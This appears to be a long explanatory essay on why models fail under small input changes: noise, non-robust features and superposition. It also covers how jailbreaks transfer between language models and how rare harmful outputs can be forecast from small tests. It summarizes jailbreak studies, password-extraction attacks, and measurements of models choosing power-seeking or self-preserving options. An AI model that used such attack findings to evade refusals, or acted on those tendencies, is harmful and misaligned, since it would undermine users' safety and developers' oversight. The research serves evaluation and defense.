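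Two images illustrate the formula's accuracy. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle." The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. At σ = 0.04, a network labeled 0.21% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image "frog." That implies a distance of 0.115, though Ford and colleagues print 0.081, and the attack found an error at 0.159. Both predictions are about 30% off, which is small compared with the gap between these distances and the length of the noise. But the panda prediction covered only the poodle label, and an attack that could target any wrong label found an error only 0.024 away. An evaluator who counts only one kind of failure under noise can therefore badly overestimate the distance to the nearest failure of any kind.

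If adversarial errors and errors under noise have the same source, a defense against one should help against the other. Adversarial training and training on noisy images each reduced both. Ford and colleagues also tested several published defenses that other researchers had already broken. These defenses kept the usual attacks from finding errors but did not remove the errors, and none of them improved accuracy under noise. Measuring accuracy under noise can therefore catch a defense that only appears to work, and it takes little compute.

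One network in the study, an adversarially trained digit classifier, did not fit the pattern. It resisted small changes but was only 78.2% accurate under noise of 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. It appears to have learned to turn each pixel black or white, which erases small changes but not large ones. Its boundary is far from flat, so its error rates under noise and under small changes don't predict each other.

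More recent measurements partly support this picture. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they found the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the closest boundary in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. For an ordinarily trained network, the changes needed to reach the boundary were too small to notice in all 50 directions. The distances grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close in between. These results count against the early guess that adversarial examples are scattered like rational numbers on a line, and fit a broad region of errors beginning just past a nearby boundary.

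Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary was still not flat. At every point they measured, it curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others, and it curved more in the directions an attack finds than in random ones. Adversarial training made it flatter. The half-space is a good first approximation for these networks, but it is least accurate in the directions an attack finds.

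### What holds for any model

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming anything about the shape of the boundary. The oldest isoperimetric result is that, of all plots with a given area, a circular one needs the least fencing. In the Gaussian version, probability under noise replaces area, and a half-space replaces the circle. Of all error sets with a given probability, a half-space has the fewest points close to it.

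Suppose a model gets a share μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, with μ below one half. Then the share of noisy copies that lie within a distance ε of some error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

Setting this expression to one half gives ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same distance as before. So for any model with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Random sampling is enough, without an attack, to refute the worst-case claim that most noisy copies have no error within that distance. For half of the noisy copies to be more than 0.5 from any error, the model's error rate would have to be below one in three million.

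The theorem applies to noisy copies of an image, not to the clean image itself. A classifier could be wrong only on the 1% of noisy copies farthest from the clean image. In 3,072 dimensions at σ = 0.1, the nearest error would then be about 5.7 away from the clean image, although half of the noisy copies would lie within 0.17 of an error. The theorem alone would therefore allow every clean image to be safe from small perturbations, so for clean images, the claim that adversarial examples follow from error rates rests on measurements of real networks.

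Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the theorem's limit and found that all were already close to it. Such a network can become much more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors on them, which is hard to achieve. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but 77.5% on new noisy images.

A good result under one kind of noise may not carry over to other changes to an image. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate on noisy and blurred images, but under the strongest contrast change its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for a network without adversarial training.

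### Errors outside the data the network learned from

A network might also fail close to its training images because its training included no points between them. The images that a data source can produce form a thin surface in pixel space, known as the data manifold, and a small arbitrary change to the pixels almost always moves an image off it. Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of natural photographs lies, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, created an artificial task with a known manifold. A program drew curves from a list of 1,200 numbers, and a network had to decide whether each curve crossed itself. The program could also compute the right answer for any curve, including one that an attack had altered.

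The researchers trained a network on 66 million of these drawings and attacked it in two ways, by changing the pixels directly and by changing the numbers used to generate the drawing. The second kind of attack always produces another genuine drawing.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack of length 0.15 | 12.86% | 92.84% |
| Strongest attack on the numbers behind the drawing | 94.8% | not compared here |

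Without any attack, the ordinary network was 98.75% accurate. Keeping the search on the manifold eliminated over 90% of the adversarial errors. The remaining errors were mostly on hard cases, such as curves that almost touch, where a person might also be wrong. Training on noisy images, which spreads the training data into the space around the manifold, had a similar effect on the pixel attack.

For a developer whose inputs all come from a known source, this is more reassuring than an average-case claim alone, because even a deliberate search on the manifold raised the error rate only from 1.25% to 5.2%. But an attacker who can submit arbitrary pixels has no reason to stay on the manifold, so the finding offers little reassurance when inputs come from strangers.

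This result also depended on unusually favorable conditions. With about 33,000 training images instead of 66 million, accuracy without any attack was only 89.35%. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the height and width of the images and scaled up the pixel attack to match, the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%. They expect the defense to need more data as images get larger. Ford and colleagues had found it much less effective on natural photographs.

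### How far the picture carries over to language models

Text has no counterpart to a barely visible change in every pixel. The formula for d has no direct meaning for text, because edits come in whole tokens and a prompt can't be moved 0.23 of the way toward another.

A similar but weaker result than the isoperimetric theorem holds for text. Suppose each of the 100 words in a prompt varies independently at random, and 1% of the resulting versions make the model fail. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, a version is on average at most about 15 word changes away from one that fails. Fifteen changes in 100 words can turn a request into a different one, so we can infer little from this about small edits. For a 10,000-word document with the same failure rate, the limit is about 152 changes, or 1.5% of the words. Long inputs are therefore more like images in this respect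 than short questions are.

Experiments comparing random with optimized edits have had mixed results. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced tokens in 300 encyclopedia passages and measured how much this changed the continuations generated by six small language models. They chose positions at random and replaced the tokens there with either random tokens or tokens selected to disrupt the model.

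| Share of tokens targeted | Change in the continuation, random tokens | Change in the continuation, optimized tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 24–26% |
| 30% | 57–58% | 61–64% |

Optimized tokens did more damage than random ones in every model, but random tokens alone produced most of that damage. In the image experiments, by contrast, random noise as small as an adversarial change has almost no effect. A random token usually makes nonsense of the phrase around it, so it is not a small change. Chan and colleagues also did not optimize the positions of the edits, which probably narrowed the gap between optimized and random tokens.

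The contrast is clearer when the aim is to overcome a refusal. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) compared optimized and random text added to harmful requests, and found that random text did not account for the optimized text's success. This matches the image results in kind, but it does not test the formula. A test would have to predict the smallest successful edit from the failure rate under random edits, then check the prediction.

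A language model's weights are continuous, and random changes to them have very different effects from deliberately chosen ones. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of several models and found that the models' test scores stayed the same up to a certain noise level, then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave its safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. By contrast, even a small change in the worst direction destroyed every ability they tested.

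Chen and colleagues connect this to jailbreaks by pointing out that changing the layer that turns tokens into vectors can have the same effect as changing the vectors themselves. But as with edits to activations, a harmful direction in this continuous space may not match any prompt someone could type.

This view fits jailbreaks that work through meaning even less well. A prompt that recasts a request as a different kind of task may share hardly any words with the original, which makes it a large change by any count of edits. The failure rate under typos or random word swaps therefore doesn't estimate how easily someone could find such a prompt. These studies also tested image classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of labels, whereas someone must judge a long answer to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded.

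Even the average-case part of the view should be applied to text with care. When a boundary is flat, random noise raises the model's score as often as it lowers it, so the average score stays the same as on the clean input. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, found that this often fails in language models. When they randomly changed a prompt's formatting and spelling without changing its meaning, many of the model's internal values shifted in a consistent direction on average. They selected tasks on which such changes had already lowered accuracy, so the results do not show how common the problem is. On one of these tasks, subtracting a constant from the model's scores recovered some of the lost accuracy, so some of the errors were regular enough to correct. An evaluator who had tested only clean prompts would still have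 underestimated how often such errors occur.

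## The view that models respond consistently to features people do not notice

Zhou and colleagues could correct some formatting errors by subtracting a constant, so those errors were systematic. On a third view, adversarial failures are systematic too, because models respond consistently to features that people do not always use to judge similarity. Two photographs that look identical to a person may differ in a fine pattern that, in real photographs, usually accompanies one label. A classifier that relies on the pattern will change its label when an attacker changes the pattern. The smoothness assumption then fails because evaluators measure closeness by human perception, which the model does not share.

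### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it points toward the right label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

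E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a classifier learns useful features even if they are not robust. These features help on normal images, but an adversary can reverse them with a tiny change.

Even the best possible classifier can be fragile. Suppose two kinds of object differ in two measurements. The first measurement averages +1 for one kind and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it separates the two kinds far better. If the measurements follow independent bell curves, the best classifier adds the first measurement to 500 times the second and checks the sign. A typical object of the first kind scores 1 + 25 = 26. Lowering its second measurement by 0.06 reduces the score to −4 and flips the label. Lowering its first measurement by 20 leaves the label unchanged.

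The change of 0.06 is six times the standard deviation of the second measurement, so it would almost never happen by chance, even though it is small next to 20. For bell-curve data like these, Ilyas and colleagues prove that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distance implied by the data's variation and the distance that limits the adversary. For a given total amount of variation, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction.

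### Training on images that look mislabeled

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, chose a target class for each training image, and changed the image slightly until the classifier assigned it that class. They then relabeled the image with the target class. The new training set looks mislabeled to a person, with birds labeled as cats and cats as deer. They trained a second classifier from scratch on these images alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

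In one version they chose the target classes at random, and in the other they gave all images of the same class the same wrong label. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
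| Altered images, target classes set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is the more surprising one because the visible features in that training set are misleading. Suppose the rule relabels birds as "cat" and cats as "deer." Every training image that looked like a cat was labeled "deer," and the only images labeled "cat" were birds with a faint pattern added. When the second classifier correctly labels a normal photograph of a cat, it has presumably found the same faint pattern there. If the patterns had been quirks of the first classifier, unrelated to real cats, the second would have learned nothing useful from them, and the visible features would have pushed its accuracy below 10%.

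The alterations may also have strengthened visible features slightly, and the second classifier could have learned from those. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with a linear classifier restricted to robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target images, so visible features explain part of that result. After training on the fixed-rule images, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. A more powerful classifier might extract more from the robust features, but in the fixed-rule images they point to the wrong label.

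Another objection is that the second classifier merely copied the first. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the experiment also works when the two classifiers have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. They agree that the second classifier learns the same features, but point out that copying useless features would not have helped it label normal images.

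Some adversarial examples, however, are quirks of one classifier. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for changes that fool one classifier while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still give the right label. These changes fooled the intended classifier 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack fooled the new one 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabeling experiment with these changes, the second classifier learned the visible features, giving the shifted label for 75.9% of normal images and the right label for only 2.5%. With standard adversarial examples, it got 23.7% right.

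Nakkiran also built a task without any fragile features, in which a classifier must tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple rule can do this correctly despite changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But 10% of the training labels were wrong, and the network was trained until it fit those labels too. It then changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel.

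Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They claim that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing every quirk would still leave some. They add that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer and that a second classifier learns nothing useful from them, which fits their explanation of transfer. In the original study, adversarial examples from the first classifier more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the fixed-rule images.

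### Grue, and which similarities support predictions

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) connects the relabeling experiment to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which seems to support the generalization that all emeralds are green. But if "grue" means green before some future date, say the start of 2100, and blue from then on, every emerald examined so far has also been grue. The same observations fit the generalization that all emeralds are grue, which predicts blue emeralds in 2100. Nobody expects blue emeralds, but it is hard to say why the first generalization is better.

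Whether the definition of a color word mentions a date depends on which words a speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to dismiss it. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before 2100 and green from then on) would define "green" as grue before 2100 and bleen from then on, which also mentions a date.

Goodman called properties projectible if they support inference to new cases. Green is projectible and grue is not, but the term does not explain why. He concluded that we favor green because it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to classify things and justify predictions. This practice could be a historical accident. W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped which similarities people notice. Ancestors who noticed properties that predicted food or danger survived more often, so we have some reason to trust our sense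 of similarity.

The developer whose model refused 1,000 harmful requests faces a version of this puzzle, because that record fits "refuses harmful requests" and "refuses harmful requests before release and complies afterwards" equally well. When the developer concludes that the model will refuse "similar" requests, this usually means requests that a person would judge similar.

Buckner points out that Quine's reply gives a reason to trust human judgments of similarity but no reason to think that other kinds of similarity fail. The features in the relabeling experiment are unnatural in Quine's sense, since people don't notice them. Yet a classifier that learned from them could label new photographs, so they may be projectible. People may also be more sensitive to these features than the experiment suggests. Buckner cites a study by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people images made to fool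 classifiers, many of which looked like nonsense. People picked the label a machine would give more often than chance.

### Signal, noise and artifact

A feature that predicts something well may not be a property of that thing. Buckner adds a third category, artifacts, to the usual division between signal, which reflects the world, and noise, which predicts nothing. Artifacts are by-products of how a system processes its input, and they can be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph shows the sun's position and brightness, but there was no flare in the scene. In signal processing, a sum of a limited number of smooth waves used to approximate a signal overshoots near each jump in that signal. This overshoot, known as the Gibbs phenomenon, shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value there.

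Buckner also describes how, when he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a visual migraine as he cycled through it. He had these migraines nowhere else in the country, so they were a perfect sign that he was in the forest, although they were not a feature of the forest itself.

The fact that people cannot see the features classifiers use does not show that those features are artifacts, though they might be. Some birds have an extra type of color receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that most people miss. Whether something counts as an artifact can also depend on its purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

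Buckner suggests three ways to investigate these features. Researchers could trace which design choices produce which features, as they did for the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated images. They could check whether the same feature appears under very different methods. They could also change the feature and see whether its supposed effects change, as they should if it is a real cause.

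An artifact is a reliable cue only while the process that produces it stays the same. Someone who locates the sun in photographs by its lens flare will go wrong once a lens hood removes the flare. Similarly, a classifier that relies on artifacts could do well on every test image from one source and fail when the camera or file format changes.

### Features that share space inside a network

Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of neural networks, have proposed a mechanism that could produce such artifacts. They often treat each concept a network recognizes as a direction in the space of its activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and networks seem to need many more. Llama 3 8B, for example, uses 4,096 dimensions to choose among more than 128,000 tokens. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions,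 by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. The features then interfere with one another. If feature i is present with strength a_i and has direction v_i, of length 1, then the network's reading of feature j is

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all other features i.

On normal inputs most features are absent, so the sum is small. An attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, raising each by 0.2 adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading, as if feature j were fully present.

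Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each input contains several groups of numbers, and the correct label is the group with the largest total. The network passes the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are groups. Since the label follows from arithmetic, the researchers could check that an attack had left the correct answer unchanged. The attacks they found by search pointed close to the direction expected from interference between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were groups, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

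They then trained networks from different random starting points and tried each network's adversarial examples on the others. The result depended on which groups tended to be active together in the training data.

| Groups active together in the training data | Arrangement of features across networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | Different in each network | 5% |
| Fixed pairs | Partly alike | 33% |
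| One pattern covering all groups | Nearly the same, apart from rotation | 98% |

Features that often occur together interfere with each other more, so training pushes the directions that represent them further apart. The more patterns of co-occurrence the data contain, the fewer arrangements of these directions work well. Networks trained separately on similar data therefore settle on similar arrangements and share weaknesses.

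The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues forced CIFAR-10 classifiers to pass their final representation through a narrow layer and measured how well interference predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. When the layer had two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause.

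Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they found that those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. For the image classifier ResNet18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. It appeared to, judging by how accurately a second network could reconstruct the classifier's activations from a few features at a time.

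Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition also explains the relabeling experiment, because the alterations activate mixtures of features that are useful on normal images. But interference looks more like an artifact than a signal. Stevinson and colleagues describe an attack that changed a classifier's label from "truck" to "car," and also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship." The artificial task also shows a weakness in Buckner's suggestion to look for the same feature under different methods. When attacks transferred 98% of the time, nearly all the networks agreed on the wrong label, even though the correct label, determined by arithmetic, had not changed. Agreement among models trained on similar data therefore does not show that they have detected something real.

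### Jailbreaks that work on several models

Jailbreaks also transfer between language models, though unevenly. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict when they transfer. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open-weight models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and an automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and the prompt succeeds if at least one score is 0.5 or higher.

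The researchers compared two models' internal representations by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. They measured transfer as the chance that a jailbreak prompt that succeeded on one model had a higher strength on the other than a prompt that failed on the first. A value of 0.5 would mean that strength on one model does not help predict success on the other.

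Across the 380 pairings, no two highly similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar models showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for it. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues also tried to increase similarity directly. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions, and included the imitator's own refusals in the training data so that it would keep refusing harmful ones. In the pair that changed most, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two lists of 100 prompts shared about 59 on average, up from 44. In all three pairs, jailbreaks from the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation, but three pairs are few, and the training may also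 have transferred answering habits that the similarity score does not measure.

These results are stronger evidence that language models share weaknesses than that the weaknesses are hidden from people. Many of the 33 strategies, such as role-play and appeals to authority, change a prompt in ways anyone would notice. Similar training conversations can explain why two models both respond to a fictional framing, without any invisible feature. Optimized strings that look like nonsense are closer to adversarial images.

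### Where transfer fails

Such strings often fail to transfer between models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to jailbreak with such strings, even when the researchers optimized the string on the model itself. Models trained only on example answers seemed safe because they refused a range of unsafe instructions, but they were highly susceptible to these strings.

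A transfer can also fail by chance when only one answer is sampled per prompt. For nearly one in five of the prompts that Angell and colleagues tested, the scores of the ten answers to the same prompt ranged all the way from 0 to 1.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation for why some attacks fail to transfer between models. Two networks can give the same output for every input even though their internal representations are rotated relative to each other. Any change to the input then affects both outputs equally, but the same change to both internal representations can affect the outputs differently, because each network's later layers are matched to its own rotation. If the rotation is random and the representations have 4,096 dimensions, the best small change for attacking the first network has on average only about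 1.2% as much effect on the second, and is as likely to hinder the attack as to help it.

Gupta and colleagues' experiments mostly fit this account. They optimized sequences of vectors, used in place of words at the start of a prompt, to jailbreak one language model. The sequences rarely worked on independently developed models but did work on other versions of the same Llama model that they had fine-tuned on different data. The fine-tuned versions had nearly identical representations, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 between independent models. Gupta and colleagues think that images given to a language model behave like internal changes because each model translates them into its own representation. They think this is why earlier researchers could not get image jailbreaks to transfer between models.

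The explanation doesn't make text attacks predictable. Gupta and colleagues optimized a text string on two models that accept both images and text, then tried it on 14 others. The string succeeded on anywhere from 0% to 100% of harmful requests, depending on the model. It tended to work better on models built on the same underlying language model.

### Predicting one model's failures from another's

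If jailbreaks transfer from large models to small ones, a small model could serve as a warning system that needs little compute. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates this idea and describes a jailbreak prompt, made for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, that also drew an unsafe response from OPT-125M, a model with 125 million. OPT-125M had no safety training, so it might also have complied with the same request without the jailbreak. A useful warning system would have to respond differently to jailbreaks and to ordinary requests.

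Transfer can help a developer decide what to test. A jailbreak that works on one model is worth trying on others, especially models built from the same base. Inferring that a model is safe because a similar one passed its tests is much harder. The transfer measure that Angell and colleagues use compares how models rank prompts by strength, not how often the models fail. Suppose 10,000 prompts rank the same on two models, but their strengths run from 0 to 0.1 on the first and from 0 to 1 on the second. Transfer by this measure would be perfect, although the first model gives almost no harmful help and the second gives a great deal. If the first model refused every prompt completely, all its strengths would be zero, and a developer could not use its results to choose which prompts to try first on the second.

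The similarity score does not close this gap, because Angell and colleagues calculated it from harmless prompts to keep it independent of refusal training. Two models can organize harmless prompts similarly and still differ in how readily they refuse. Even with identical refusal training, each could have its own weaknesses, as Nakkiran's image classifier did.

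## The view that rare failures can be forecast from small tests

If every model may have weaknesses of its own, a developer cannot expect to find them all before release, but on a fourth view she can still estimate how bad they are. Even if nobody can predict which prompt will make a model misbehave, the most failure-prone prompts in a large collection may follow a regular pattern that a small test can reveal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method for developers who can test a few thousand prompts but expect users to send billions.

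### A line through the ten worst prompts

When a model refuses every test prompt, a count of failures gives a developer nothing to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p. Of two prompts that both drew refusals, one may have a one-in-a-billion chance of eliciting a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-thousand chance. The researchers convert each probability to a score,

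ψ = −log(−log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p, and it spreads out probabilities that would otherwise all sit close to zero.

Write S(ψ) for the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. A straight line means that the worst prompt's −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

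Suppose the top 1-in-100 prompt in a test has an elicitation probability p of 0.000001, and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt has a probability of 0.0001. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast extends that trend, with −log p falling by another third for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Rarity of the prompt | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
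| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of these 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see no failure. She could then use the usual bound for zero observed failures to conclude that the average failure rate is at most about 0.3%, but she would not learn that one prompt in 100,000 probably produces a failure 1.7% of the time.

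The same line also forecasts how many prompts exceed a given elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt is answered once. In the example, the worst of 100,000 prompts has a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer, but the chance of at least one harmful answer across all 100,000 is about 10%, because many slightly safer prompts add to the overall risk.

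Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of draws above a high score is nearly linear in the score. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used. They expect a similar pattern here because picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimization. The analogy is a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that it works.

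The forecast assumes that the highest elicitation probabilities in the whole collection of prompts thin out at a steady rate. This assumption about the tail replaces smoothness across inputs, so similar prompts can have very different probabilities, and the forecast doesn't need a measure of distance between prompts.

### How close the forecasts came

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They drew small test sets from these prompts, made forecasts for much larger sets, and compared the forecasts with the actual values. They studied Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For comparison, they used a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and so depends mostly on ordinary prompts.

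| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are measured in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means that forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 50 on average. The errors were very uneven, though. Of these forecasts, 72% came within a factor of ten, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

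For safety, the direction of an error matters as much as its size, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. Larger tests reduced the average error, from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to about 1.3 with 1,000.

The large relative errors partly reflect how the researchers measured harm. To save computation, they used the probability that the model would produce one exact sentence containing the dangerous information. These probabilities were tiny, so forecasts of the highest probability had an average absolute error of less than 0.02. The measure also misses answers that give the same information in different words.

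In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked whether each answer contained a key term. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in use would be no worse than the worst one in the test would have given an error of a factor of three. However, these forecasts extended only to 10,000 prompts. When the worst prompt in the test had an elicitation probability below 50% and the worst one in use exceeded 50%, the forecast anticipated this only three times in four.

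The method also worked without an adversary. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to an application, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The method's forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, on the questions developers most need to forecast, where no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above one half. Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model does in open-ended work.

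Sampling thousands of answers per prompt to estimate the elicitation probabilities for a forecast takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed by using importance sampling. They alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as one thousandth of an answer each time it occurs. The method requires access to the model's weights, but it matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

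Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test was easier than a real forecast because the larger set was only about twice the size of the smaller one. Also, each request had 25 rewordings, so a random split would put some rewordings of nearly every request in both sets.

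Nobody has checked a forecast at the scale developers want. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because they needed to measure the true answer to check their forecasts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by six orders of magnitude.

### When the test lacks the worst kind of prompt

The forecast depends on the test prompts and the later prompts coming from the same source, as they did in all these experiments. In the worked example, suppose one prompt in 50,000 is of a different kind, perhaps in a language neglected in safety training, and has an elicitation probability of 50%. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one. The developer would therefore almost certainly forecast an elicitation probability of 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, but there would be an 86% chance that those prompts include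 at least one with a probability of 50%.

In this example, the source of the prompts stays the same and the test is a fair random sample, but it is too small to contain the kind of prompt that matters. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates this problem from other sources of error. When the line uses ten points, chance variation in which prompts enter the test usually raises the forecast, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Curvature in the true tail can raise or lower the forecast. When a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test, the forecast is too low.

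Forecasts seem to be less accurate for real prompts than for machine-written ones. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open-weight models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on messages from real chatbot users that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast of the highest probability was too low. In one case, selected to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the later set was only eight times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues used one model and one instruction to generate all the prompts for each question, so their prompts probably varied less than real users' messages.

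Forecasts become less accurate when the source of the prompts changes. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum gave a small model a password to keep secret and forecast how likely the most effective prompt was to extract it. The squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when they took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attempts and the later prompts from the other families. They also prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sources of prompts can be almost indistinguishable by standard statistical measures while their worst prompts differ by any amount. A developer therefore cannot validate a forecast by showing that typical test prompts resemble typical real ones.

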